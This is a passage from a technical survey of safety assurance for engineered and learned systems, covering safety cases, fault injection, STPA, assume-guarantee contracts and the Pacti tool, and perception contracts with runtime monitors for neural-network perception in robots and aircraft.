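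This handover fails in practice for several reasons. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019) describes car makers and suppliers exchanging requirements in documents that the car maker often changes later. The safety consultancy exida argues in *SEooC Is No Longer About Safety, It's About Liability and Blamethrowing* that suppliers deliver huge safety manuals to protect themselves and have no forum in which to suggest an easier solution elsewhere in the car. This is an opinion piece, but a supplier who may be liable for an omission does have a reason to list everything. According to MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), no single organisation is responsible for assuring that all aspects of automated driving work together.

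Recording assumptions as short, separate entries may help engineers check them. Eclipse S-CORE's *SW-platform Assumptions*, written for a shared automotive software platform, gives each assumption its own entry with a status, a safety level and the party who must fulfil it. Under one entry, the integrator must use an operating system that complies with a particular standard. An engineer can check that entry and mark it as done, which is harder with a paragraph in a long manual.

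A sensor can also be unsafe without any fault, for instance if low sun blinds it. ISO 21448 covers such hazards and has a similar procedure for parts developed separately. As *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains, the supplier documents its assumptions of use and the conditions that make its part perform badly. The car maker then checks whether those assumptions hold for the whole vehicle.

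Newer standards put more weight on a written argument for safety. UL 4600, which is for evaluating autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires such an argument and calls for measurements during operation that would show if a claim in the argument stopped being true. ISO/PAS 8800, which deals with AI in road vehicles, also calls for an assurance argument.

### Safety cases

A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The shop's safety case might claim that it never refunds more than a customer paid, because the payment service rejects any refund that would exceed the price. The evidence could be a test with thousands of repeated requests. The argument would still depend on assumptions like these:

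| Assumption | Owner | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund goes through the payment service | Finance manager | Staff refund a customer through the bank's website |
| The order record has the price the customer paid | Head of sales | The shop gives a discount after the sale |
| The payment service counts pending refunds | Payments engineer | An update makes it count only confirmed ones |

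The owner of an assumption has to check whether it is still true. The payments engineer could not own the first assumption, because an engineer would probably not know what finance staff do on the bank's website.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that a safety case can also argue that its list of assumptions is complete. A reviewer can then check whether the manufacturer has considered how people will use the system, and whether the supplier has considered how the manufacturer will install its part. A company that only follows a standard's procedure for identifying assumptions leaves the argument for completeness implicit.

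Frontier AI developers publish risk reports that serve some of the purposes of a safety case. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview states its assumption that sophisticated reasoning has to appear in the chain of thought. Reviewers can therefore test that assumption, and somebody has to retest it for each new model. It is less clear who maintains some other safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe the controls that restrict an agent's commands and access, but do not identify who updates the policies behind them.

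Leveson is sceptical of safety cases that engineers write after they finish a design, when major changes are expensive. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to favour evidence that it is. She thinks assessors should look for evidence that the system is unsafe. They can start with a written list of assumptions, though it may omit the most dangerous one.

### Sending late, wrong or missing messages

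Fault injection is a way to find out what happens when an assumption fails. Engineers deliberately delay, change or remove messages between two components and see whether the receiving component notices. The result is a record of which faults it detects and which it acts on as if nothing were wrong. For the refund agent, the tests might include these:

| Injected fault | What could happen | What should catch it |
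|---|---|---|
| The bank's confirmation is ten minutes late | The agent pays twice | The payment service counts the pending refund |
| The confirmation never arrives | The refund stays pending and nobody knows whether the customer was paid | An alert after 15 minutes |
| The confirmation arrives twice | The record shows $160 instead of $80, and the shop refuses a later valid claim | The record ignores a repeated payment number |
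| The agent sends 8000 cents and the payment service reads dollars | The customer gets $8,000 | The payment service compares the refund with the price |

Testers need to check both whether a component detected the fault and whether any harm followed. If they delay the confirmation but no customer asks twice, the shop loses nothing and the test appears to pass, even though the weakness is still there.

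Rober and colleagues used this method on a small scale. They added an error to their four-legged robot's position estimate, and the standard safety filter could not detect the error.

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) combine fault injection with STPA for learned neural-network controllers. Such a controller has no separate modules to analyse, so they divide its mission into phases and disturb each one. They demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery drone that must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. The disturbances include sensor data up to five frames late, motors that respond up to five time steps late, and a sensor with up to half its view blocked.

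Even a short delay matters at the drone's top speed of 15 m/s. If its sensor produced 20 frames a second, data five frames late would be a quarter of a second old, and the drone would have flown 3.75 m in that time. This is 15 times the distance it has to keep from obstacles.

Combinations of faults quickly become too numerous to test. The method has eight kinds of disturbance, so testing every combination at six levels each would take 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, flights. Testing only pairs of disturbances would take 28 × 36 = 1,008 flights, but could miss a crash that needs three at once. Senczyszyn and colleagues save time by concentrating their tests on the conditions that seem most critical, but choosing those conditions again relies on someone's judgement.

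### Imagination and long lists

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA's four types of unsafe command are provably complete, but an analysis can still miss hazards because the analysts have to think of the situations in which a command would be unsafe. If they forgot that customers can open a second chat, they could fill in every row of the table and still miss the double refund. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards.

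The handbook reports that, in comparisons, STPA found every cause that older methods found and many more, often involving software. In some cases, only STPA identified the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. That is the right kind of test, but Leveson developed STPA, and independent comparisons would be more convincing. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal way to build scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to make gaps easier to find.

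Two analysts working separately can estimate how much they have both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one finds n₁ assumptions, the other finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂/m

Suppose two analysts find 20 and 15 unstated assumptions, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, and they have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. This formula assumes that the analysts' omissions are independent. In practice, both will find the obvious assumptions and overlook the obscure ones, so the real number missing is probably higher.

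Language models can suggest more scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates an empty entry for every command and every type of unsafe command. A language model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The researchers also ran the tool on its own design to see whether it would arrive at their 29 safety principles for such tools. A stronger pair of models recovered 26 and a weaker pair 15. Because the researchers already knew these principles, the test doesn't measure how many unknown hazards the models would find. For systems described in a formal model, algorithms can derive some assumptions.

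More suggestions also mean longer lists. Tetteh and colleagues' tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. If each command had three scenarios and each scenario revealed one assumption, the longest list would have 549 entries. Checking every entry for ten minutes a month would take more than 90 hours a month, and people would probably soon start marking entries as checked without reading them.

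Leveson replies that good design can enforce many assumptions, and that signposts limit how often people must check the rest. She wrote the TCAS specification, including its assumptions, in her spare time over a few months, but she had already helped to certify the system. A team starting from nothing would need longer. She also advises against using estimated probabilities to shorten the list, because people are bad at predicting rare events. A team with little time could start with the assumptions that no component enforces and that another team could break without noticing. In the refund example, the bank's confirmation time would be near the top of the list, because the bank could change it without telling the shop.

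## Assume-guarantee contracts and how they compose

A list of assumptions records what each component needs, but engineers still have to check whether the other components provide it. Assume-guarantee contracts turn much of this checking into a calculation. Each contract states what one component assumes and what it guarantees. Using rules for combining contracts, engineers can work out what the whole system guarantees, what it still assumes about its surroundings, and whether one component can replace another.

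### Contracts as sets of behaviours

A behaviour is a record of one possible run of the system, with a value for everything the engineers chose to model. For the warehouse robot, these values could be whether glass was in front of the sensor, the range error, the delay, the braking rate and the stopping distance. The assumption A is the set of all behaviours in which the component's assumptions are true, and the guarantee G is the set of all behaviours in which its guarantees are true. A component M is the set of all behaviours it allows.

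Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, say that M satisfies the contract C = (A, G) if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

The symbol ∩ means "and", and ⊆ means "is contained in". The guarantees must be true whenever the assumptions are true, but M may do anything when the assumptions are false.

The robot's sensor and safety filter could have these contracts:

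| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | There is no glass ahead | The range error is at most 0.1 m and the delay at most 0.1 s |
| Filter | The range error is at most 0.1 m, the delay is at most 0.1 s, and the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s² or more | The robot needs at most 1.00 m to stop |

The filter's figure comes from the stopping-distance formula, with a top speed of 1.5 m/s that the motors cannot exceed.

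Behaviours outside A do not matter, so engineers can add all of them to G without changing which components satisfy the contract. The guarantee becomes G ∪ ¬A ("G or not A"), and a contract in this form is called saturated. The filter's saturated guarantee is that the robot needs at most 1.00 m to stop, or the readings were too late or inaccurate, or the brakes were too weak. Saturation gives equivalent contracts the same form and shortens the rules for combining them. Every G in the formulas below is saturated.

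*Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) defines a contract as compatible if some environment can meet its assumptions, and consistent if some component can satisfy it. Suppose one engineer writes that the filter may assume a delay below 0.1 seconds, and another adds that it may assume a delay above 0.2 seconds. No environment can meet both assumptions, so the contract is incompatible. Every filter would satisfy it, including one that never brakes, because the assumptions can never both be true. A contract that requires the filter to always keep the robot moving and always hold it still is inconsistent, because no filter could do both. Both mistakes are easy to make when several people add requirements to a long document.

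### Combining the sensor and the filter

Composition gives the contract of a system that consists of two components. Benveniste and colleagues define it as

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The system guarantees everything that its components guarantee. Its assumption A includes the behaviours that satisfy both components' assumptions, A₁ ∩ A₂, and also those in which the sensor or the filter breaks its own contract, ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂). The second term is there because the sensor is supposed to meet the filter's assumption about error and delay, so a customer who buys the whole robot should not have to ensure it. A behaviour falls outside A only when both components meet their contracts and some assumption still fails, so the cause must lie outside the two components.

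Five runs of the robot show how this works:

| Run | Sensor's contract | Filter's contract | Cause of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold and the robot stops in 1.00 m | Kept | Kept | No problem |
| There is no glass, but the delay is 0.4 s and the robot needs 1.45 m | Broken | Kept | Sensor |
| The readings and brakes are good, but the filter brakes late and the robot needs 1.20 m | Kept | Broken | Filter |
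| The sensor misses a glass door and the robot hits it | Kept | Kept | Glass |
| The readings are good, but the robot brakes at 1.2 m/s² and needs 1.19 m | Kept | Kept | Brakes |

Only the last two runs are outside A. The robot's contract therefore has two assumptions left, that there is no glass ahead and that the brakes can deliver 1.5 m/s². If both are true, the sensor's contract guarantees that the readings meet the filter's assumption about error and delay, and the filter's contract then guarantees that the robot stops within 1.00 m. The robot's contract no longer needs the assumption about error and delay because the sensor's contract guarantees it.

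The filter's guarantee depends on the assumption about glass, but the filter's contract does not state it. A customer who read only that contract would not know to put stickers on the glass doors. Composition puts the assumption in the system's contract, where the customer can see it.

Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, derive the same formula by requiring that each component, together with the system's surroundings, be an acceptable environment for the other. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the formula for any number of components. If the brakes get a contract that guarantees a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² on a dry floor, the assumption about brakes in the robot's contract is replaced by an assumption that the floor is dry.

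Contracts can also help after a failure, since the table distinguishes a faulty sensor from a sensor in the wrong building. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses contract composition to diagnose faults.

### Replacing a component

In symbols, a new contract C′ refines an old contract C if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G, so that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Suppose the robot's brakes have a contract that guarantees 1.5 m/s² on a dry floor. The company could consider four replacements:

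| Replacement | Assumption | Guaranteed braking | Does it refine the old contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger brakes | Dry floor | 1.8 m/s² | Yes |
| Wet-floor brakes | Dry or wet floor | 1.5 m/s² | Yes |
| Cheaper brakes | Dry floor | 1.2 m/s² | No, they guarantee less |
| Light-duty brakes | Dry floor and a load under 50 kg | 1.5 m/s² | No, they assume more |

With the cheaper brakes, the robot needs 0.15 + 0.94 + 0.10 = 1.19 m to stop, so the filter would brake too late, as it did with the cheaper wheels. The light-duty brakes are easier to accept by mistake, because they match the old ones in any test with a small load.

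If a new component refines the old one's contract, the system's contract still holds and nobody has to analyse the rest of the system again. This is the main attraction of contracts for companies that buy parts from several suppliers. A failed refinement check means only that the old argument no longer applies. The cheaper brakes would be safe if the company also limited the robot to 1.3 m/s, since it would then need only about 0.93 m to stop. But somebody has to do that calculation and change the limit before fitting the brakes.

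### When two contracts depend on each other

The sensor's contract does not depend on the filter, so the argument for the robot runs in one direction. Many components do depend on each other, and the same kind of argument can fail for them.

Suppose the company fits motors capable of 2.5 m/s, so software has to keep the robot to 1.5 m/s. The planner's contract is that it keeps to this limit if the filter does, and the filter's contract is that it keeps to the limit if the planner does. These contracts don't guarantee that the robot stays within 1.5 m/s, even though each seems to provide what the other assumes, because both are satisfied if neither component keeps to the limit.

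But suppose the planner and the filter each take their speed limit from the other's settings. If both are set to 2.5 m/s, neither limits the robot to a safe speed. Each still satisfies its contract, because it would use 1.5 m/s if the other did.

Applying the composition formula avoids this mistake. The resulting contract guarantees that both components keep to the limit, assuming that at least one of them does. This is correct but useless, because the assumption is about the robot's own software and nobody outside can make it true. If an assumption about an internal part remains after composition, the contracts may therefore be circular.

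In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) showed how to make such reasoning sound for programs that communicate by messages. A program's guarantee must hold for all messages up to and including the latest one if its assumption held for all the earlier ones. The guarantee must therefore hold for the first message without relying on the assumption.

*Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) states the rule in terms of steps. If the environment meets the assumption through step n, the component must meet its guarantee through step n + 1. The planner therefore has to stay below 1.5 m/s at the first step, before the filter has done anything, so it needs its own safe starting value and cannot just copy the filter's.

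A short proof shows that the robot then stays within the limit. If the planner or the filter ever exceeds 1.5 m/s, there must be a first step at which this happens. Both components stayed within the limit at every earlier step, so the assumption of the component that exceeds it held until then, and that component breaks its contract. This cannot happen if both components satisfy their contracts. The argument also works if both exceed the limit at the same step.

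This argument depends on finding a first violation. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) shows that it works when the assumptions are safety properties, which say that something bad never happens. It can fail for liveness properties, which say that something good eventually happens. Suppose the planner will eventually send a route if the filter eventually reports that it is ready, and the filter will eventually report that it is ready if the planner eventually sends a route. Each could wait for the other forever. Neither breaks its contract at any particular moment, so the proof has no first violation to use.

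A deadline can solve this problem, because a missed deadline happens at a definite time. If the planner must send a route within five seconds unless the filter has already missed its own deadline, the planner can no longer wait indefinitely.

Even sound circular reasoning gives little protection against faults. If a memory error raises the planner's limit to 2.5 m/s, the planner breaks its contract, and the filter may then copy the higher limit without breaking its own. One fault can therefore defeat both components, even though they look like two layers of protection. A motor controller that limits speed to 1.5 m/s, whatever the planner and filter do, would be a real second layer, and the argument would no longer be circular.

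Engineers may lose little by avoiding circular arguments. Namjoshi and Trefler show that several circular proof rules are sound but cannot prove every true property of a system. They offer a circular rule that can, and show how to efficiently convert proofs that use their circular rules into non-circular ones.

### Working out what a missing component must do

Engineers often have most of a system and need to specify the last part. Dividing the system's contract by the contract of the existing parts gives the answer, which is called the quotient. If C = (A, G) is the system's contract and C′ = (A′, G′) is the contract of the existing parts, the quotient is

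C/C′ = (A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′))

The missing part may assume that the system's assumptions hold and that the existing parts meet their contracts. It must ensure that the system meets its guarantees and that the existing parts' assumptions hold. This contract, called the quotient, is the least demanding one with which the whole system works, so it leaves a supplier as much freedom as possible.

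Suppose the company has the filter and the brakes and needs a sensor. The quotient of the robot's contract by the filter's contract requires a range error of at most 0.1 m and a delay of at most 0.1 seconds, as before. But these limits are stricter than the robot needs. At 1.5 m/s, with 0.75 m for braking, it can stop within 1.00 m whenever

1.5τ + e ≤ 0.25

Here τ is the delay in seconds and e is the range error in metres. If the filter's contract assumes only this, the quotient places no further requirement on the sensor. A supplier could then offer sensors that the original limits would have ruled out, such as a fast one with a delay of 0.05 seconds and an error of 0.175 m, or a slow, accurate one with a delay of 0.15 seconds and an error of 0.025 m.

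The quotient can also reveal requirements that engineers would not think to write down. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) applies it to a simulated warehouse robot that has to reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 m from a worker who crosses its path. The missing part is the controller that turns a planned path into speed and steering commands. The obvious requirement for the controller covers only those two goals, reaching the dock and keeping away from the worker.

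But the robot's perception software locates people accurately only while the robot turns slowly enough for the camera image and the laser scan to line up. The robot's position-tracking software and its drive also assume limits on how fast it turns. A controller could meet the mission requirement as written and still turn fast enough to make the worker's reported position wrong. The quotient includes all three limits because it requires the controller to satisfy the other components' assumptions.

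Unit tests can miss this problem because testers often replace a component's neighbours with stand-ins that always behave perfectly. A perfect stand-in for the perception software reports the worker's position correctly however fast the robot turns, so the controller passes. Damera and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can reveal the resulting failure. But once the limits are in the contract, the same test can check the turning rate directly.

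In the study, a language model designs the controller by writing code. An engineer might learn about the turning limits in a design review, but the model has only the information in the task it receives. Engineers could add the limits to the task by hand, which would not take long for three neighbours, but calculated limits stay up to date when a neighbour's contract changes.

A quotient can be consistent and still impossible to build. One of the limits in the study applies to the robot's turning rate during the two seconds before it stops. If a worker steps out unexpectedly, the controller cannot go back and turn more slowly. The contract still passes the consistency check because set theory does not exclude a controller that knows the future. The practical solution is to always turn slowly, which makes the robot less agile but satisfies the limit whenever it has to stop.

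### What Pacti automates

Engineers can do these calculations on paper for two components with a few assumptions each, but they need software for larger systems. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents an open-source tool that checks refinement and calculates compositions and quotients. The tool can also merge contracts that cover different aspects of the same component, such as its function and its power use.

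Pacti works with contracts whose assumptions and guarantees are linear inequalities. Suppose one component accepts inputs up to 2 and guarantees that its output is never larger than its input. That output feeds a second component, which accepts only inputs up to 1. Pacti calculates that the combined system accepts only inputs up to 1. It also removes the signal between the components, so the combined contract mentions only what a user of the system can see.

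Pacti reports an error if the components do not fit together. In one example, a circuit adds two numbers and passes the sum to another adder. The sum can reach 11.625, but the connection can carry only numbers below 8. Each adder works correctly by itself, and Pacti finds the mismatch from their contracts before anyone builds the circuit.

*Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Rouquette, Pinto and Incer, 2024) uses Pacti to plan a small spacecraft's approach to an asteroid. The spacecraft has to turn in different directions to send data to Earth, charge its battery, observe the asteroid and correct its course. Each task has a contract that relates the battery charge, stored data and navigation error at the end of the task to their values at the start.

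Pacti checked 20,000 combinations of spacecraft capabilities and mission requirements. For a sequence of five steps, this took about 3 minutes and 10 seconds, and 401 combinations worked. For 20 steps, it took 4 minutes and 11 seconds, and 244 worked. Each check covers every component that satisfies the contracts, whereas a simulation tests one design in one set of conditions. But the speed depends on simple models in which each task uses or produces energy and data at a rate within a fixed range.

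Pacti also produced an assumption that was in none of the original contracts. Each task's contract assumed only that the battery charge was not below zero when the task began. The contract for the whole sequence also required the initial charge to cover the most energy the first task could use, because otherwise the spacecraft might have no charge left for the next task. Rouquette and colleagues call this assumption counter-intuitive, although it is easy to understand once stated.

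The quotient in Pacti can also set targets for components. In another example from Pacti's developers, a car must respond correctly to whatever is at a crosswalk, and its controllers work only if the detection software recognises objects often enough. Pacti calculated that the software must recognise pedestrians at least 96% of the time at a distance of 1 unit, 71% at 5 units and 60% at 10. The exact figures are only illustrative, because the developers chose a safety requirement that weakens with distance and disappears at 10 units.

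Contract calculations tend to be cautious because they combine the worst case of every component. For a small digital filter, Pacti calculated a maximum error of 0.769, which is 12% above the true maximum of 0.688 found by trying every possible input. This gap is modest, but it could grow in a long chain of components, and engineers might then reject a safe design or pay for better parts than they need.

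As its developers described it in 2023, Pacti also could not check whether a real component satisfies its contract or generate a program to monitor the assumptions during operation. It rejects pairs of components whose assumptions depend on each other's outputs, so engineers have to analyse such loops separately. Because it works with linear inequalities, it can handle the robot's trade-off between delay and error at a fixed speed, but not the full stopping-distance formula, which contains the square of the speed. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) extends the calculation of compositions and quotients to a class of formulas about how a system behaves over time.

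### Layers that run on different clocks

The robot's contracts treat delay as a single number, but its sensor and filter may run on separate computers with separate schedules. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every 50 milliseconds and needs 40 milliseconds to process it, and the filter checks for new readings every 30 milliseconds. If an obstacle comes within braking range just after a reading, up to 50 milliseconds pass before the next reading, 40 more while the sensor processes it, and up to 30 more before the filter checks for it. The delay can total 120 milliseconds, which exceeds the limit of 100, and the robot then needs 1.03 m to stop. Two teams that checked only their own component would see no problem, because each figure is well below the limit.

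*Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (Incer, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) develops a logic for writing each component's contract in terms of that component's own clock. Its example is a pendulum that software has to balance upright. A planner calculates a path for the pendulum, a faster controller on another processor makes the pendulum follow it, and an estimator measures the pendulum's position and speed. Each of these three components has a contract, and a fourth contract guarantees how often each processor runs and how old its data can be.

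The planner assumes that the estimate is close to the pendulum's true state when it reads the estimate. The estimator guarantees only that the estimate is accurate when it produces it. The two contracts fit together if

δ_E + T·D ≤ δ_P

Here δ_E is the estimator's largest error, T is the greatest age of the estimate when the planner reads it, D is the fastest the state can change, and δ_P is the largest error the planner can tolerate. For the warehouse robot, the left side would be 0.1 m plus 0.1 s at 1.5 m/s, or 0.25 m, which is exactly what the filter can tolerate.

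The planner and the controller also depend on each other. The controller assumes that each new path starts close to where the pendulum is, which is true only if the controller followed the previous path well enough. Incer and colleagues handle this circular dependence by showing that the first path starts close enough, and that if one path does, the next does too. This gives another inequality, which adds up the controller's tracking error, the gap between successive paths, the age of the data in both directions and the variation in the planner's timing.

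In a simulation that met all the conditions, the pendulum stayed within its limits. Incer and colleagues then delayed each path's arrival at the controller by twice the planner's shortest cycle time. This broke the inequality, and the pendulum went outside its limits. Such delays always exist in practice because the planner needs time to calculate, but designers often ignore them. One simulation does not establish how much delay the pendulum could have tolerated, since the inequality is conservative and a smaller violation might have been harmless.

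### What contracts leave out

When the robot hits a glass door, the sensor and the filter have both satisfied their contracts, because the sensor's guarantee applied only without glass and the filter's applied only with accurate readings. Logicians say that a contract holds vacuously when its assumptions are false. A report that every component satisfied its contract is therefore no evidence that the system was safe, unless somebody also checked the assumptions.

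Engineers can add a contract for what happens when the main assumption fails. Benveniste and colleagues describe a control unit and a monitoring unit that can shut the system down. One contract guarantees the correct output if the control unit works, and another guarantees that a particular dangerous output never occurs if the monitoring unit works. Together they provide some protection unless both units fail. For the warehouse robot, an extra contract could require the filter to brake if no reading arrives for 0.2 seconds. This would help if the sensor died, but not if it missed a glass door, because it would still be sending readings.

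Contracts of this kind also cannot express every property that matters for safety, because they apply to one behaviour at a time. A remote assistant's average response time, for example, depends on many runs, and so does confidentiality. *Hypercontracts* gives the example of a system with a secret input, a public input and an output that must not reveal the secret. A component could follow the rule that the output must equal the public input in every run and still leak the secret, if it allows only runs in which the two inputs are the same. An engineer has to compare runs to find the leak. Incer and colleagues extend the theory to such properties by defining contracts over sets of components instead of sets of behaviours. Other extensions add probabilities.

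No extension can include a variable that nobody thought of. The robot's original specification guaranteed that it would stop before hitting a stationary obstacle. The filter's contract omits the word "stationary" and covers only the robot's stopping distance, and none of the variables describes how an obstacle moves. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s. In the 1.1 seconds the robot takes to stop, including the delay, the person covers 1.10 m. The robot can therefore hit the person even though every contract holds and every refinement check passes.

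An analyst using a method such as STPA might notice the missing variable by asking when braking could come too late. Once the contracts include the obstacle's speed, it is easy to calculate that the filter would have to brake when the person was still 2.10 m away, more than twice the distance in its current contract.

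## Contracts and monitors for learned perception

The contract for the warehouse robot's sensor limited its range error to 0.1 m and its delay to 0.1 seconds. Nobody can write a comparable contract for a neural network that recognises pedestrians, because an engineer would have to define, in terms of pixels, every image that contains a pedestrian, even one who is half hidden by a van on a wet night. Engineers train a network for this task because they don't have such a definition.

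Engineers can instead work backwards from the controller that uses the network's output, because a controller can often tolerate large errors. At full speed, the warehouse robot travels 0.90 m between a reading and the point where it stops, and its filter brakes when the measured distance is 1.00 m or less. If an obstacle is 5 m away, readings of 2 m and 20 m are equally safe, because the robot keeps driving either way. If the obstacle is 0.90 m away, the reading has to be 1.00 m or less for the robot to stop in time. Engineers can work out these limits on the readings without defining anything about images.

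### The weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues) automates this reasoning for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and point no more than 35° away from it.

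The method leaves the network out and works out which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe:

1. Engineers model the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite set of states. In the simplest version, the aircraft is left of the centre line, near it or right of it, and it points left, straight or right.
2. They let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and a program finds every sequence of events that leads to an unsafe state.
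3. The program hides everything except the estimates, because a monitor may have nothing else to go on. If a sequence of estimates could lead to either a safe or an unsafe state, it counts as unsafe.
4. The program removes the unsafe sequences. The rest form the weakest assumption, which permits every sequence of estimates that is certain to keep the modelled aircraft safe.

In the simplest version, the weakest assumption has seven states. These are four of them, and the other three are mirror images of the last three rows:

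| Where the aircraft is | The next estimate must make the controller |
|---|---|
| Near the line, pointing straight | Do anything |
| Near the line, pointing right | Turn left or go straight |
| Right of the line, pointing straight | Turn left or go straight |
| Right of the line, pointing right | Turn left |

Suppose the aircraft is near the line and pointing straight, but the network places it on the left. The controller turns right, which takes the aircraft to the right of the line. The assumption permits this mistake, but the next estimate must make the controller turn left. That estimate can also be wrong, because the controller still turns left if the network reports that the aircraft is near the line and pointing right. Testers can therefore accept some wrong estimates. For an image taken from the right of the line with the aircraft pointing right, three of the nine possible estimates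 are acceptable.

The assumption stays small when the model is more detailed. With 101 position bands instead of three, the model of the controller and aircraft has 92,709 states, but the assumption has 301. The program took 82 seconds to generate it.

Engineers can also check the assumption during operation with a program called a runtime monitor, which here would stop the aircraft when an estimate broke the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a model checker, which explores every possible run of a model, to confirm that the modelled aircraft stays safe with this monitor.

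But the monitor might stop the aircraft often. On 11,108 test images, TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly 96% of the time when the aircraft pointed left, but only 52% of the time when it pointed right. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of a violation approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. The error rates in their appendix imply that, if an aircraft starts on the centre line, the monitor has an 8% chance of stopping it within two estimates and about a 50% chance within ten. This calculation treats the errors in successive images as independent, which they probably aren't.

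The monitor also makes assumptions. It infers the aircraft's position from the starting point and the commands that the estimates produce, and never measures the true position. If the aircraft skids on a wet taxiway, it may no longer be where the monitor's model places it, and the monitor could then permit an unsafe estimate.

### Learning contracts from images

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, use data from the network as well. Their method needs an invariant, a condition that rules out accidents and stays true once it is true. Let R be the set of states that satisfy the invariant, x the vehicle's true state and x̂ the network's estimate. If g(x̂) is the controller's response and f gives the vehicle's next state, the estimate is acceptable when

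x ∈ R implies f(x, g(x̂)) ∈ R

A perception contract is a set of acceptable pairs (x, x̂). It should include all the acceptable pairs that the network produced on a set of sample images. Two programs construct it. One builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, that accepts those pairs. The other searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the first program builds a new tree that excludes that pair, and the search starts again.

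Astorga and colleagues tried this on an electric vehicle that uses a network called LaneNet to stay in its lane. They collected 24,144 simulated images and divided the vehicle's possible positions and headings into 40 regions. In ten of these regions, some of the network's estimates would have broken the invariant. With the most flexible kind of contract and a speed between 2.5 and 3 m/s, the method found a contract for all 40 regions.

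They then used 800 simulated drives to test how well such contracts classify new estimates. The contracts classified 99.9% of estimates correctly in regions where all the training estimates had been safe, but only 88.6% in regions where some had been dangerously wrong, such as near the edge of the road with the camera facing away from the lane.

The other study used a small robot that drives between rows of corn 0.76 m apart. In 11 of its 25 regions, some estimates were unsafe. The method succeeded in four of those regions when a contract could refer only to the size of the error, and in all 11 when it could also refer to the robot's true position and heading. A single error limit for all situations would therefore be a poor contract for this robot.

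Contracts can also reveal errors that cause no trouble at the time. In one image, LaneNet detected two lanes on a three-lane road, so the vehicle kept its heading when it should have steered right. This did not break the invariant at low speed, but would have at higher speed. A check against the contract would have caught the error even if the vehicle had passed a slow test drive.

All of these images and drives were simulated. The proofs also have a gap, because the checking program sometimes found only false counterexamples caused by approximations in its arithmetic. Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract in those cases, though they acknowledge they had not proved it safe.

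### Landing in different light

An aircraft's camera may give good estimates at noon and bad ones at sunset. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) therefore look simultaneously for a contract and the conditions in which it holds. These conditions form the system's operational design domain.

They use a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the aircraft is from its planned path. It is half the square of the position error in metres, plus terms for errors in orientation. The aircraft should end up where V is at most 6.48, which corresponds to a position error of 3.6 m if the orientation is perfect (3.6²/2 = 6.48). For each true state x, the contract gives a set M(x) of estimates that the network might produce, in the form of a ball with a centre and a radius. The contract is acceptable if, everywhere outside the target region,

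dV/dt ≤ −0.001 for every estimate in M(x)

V then keeps falling whichever of these estimates the controller receives, so the aircraft approaches its path.

To find such a contract, a program collects estimates over a wide range of conditions and makes the balls large enough to contain a chosen share of them. If V might not fall, the program narrows the range of conditions and tries again. Li and colleagues applied this to a simulated landing that starts 2.3 km from touchdown at a height of 120 m and descends at 3°. A network finds reference points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position. The method found a contract and a set of safe conditions for simulator images with varying light and sun angle, and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare with varying light and snow.

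*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method, which checked that the aircraft stayed in a narrowing corridor. After 12 rounds of refinement, the contract contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates. All 30 simulated landings in the permitted conditions stayed in the corridor, while eight of ten landings in other conditions left it. By the 3/n rule, 30 successes show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10%.

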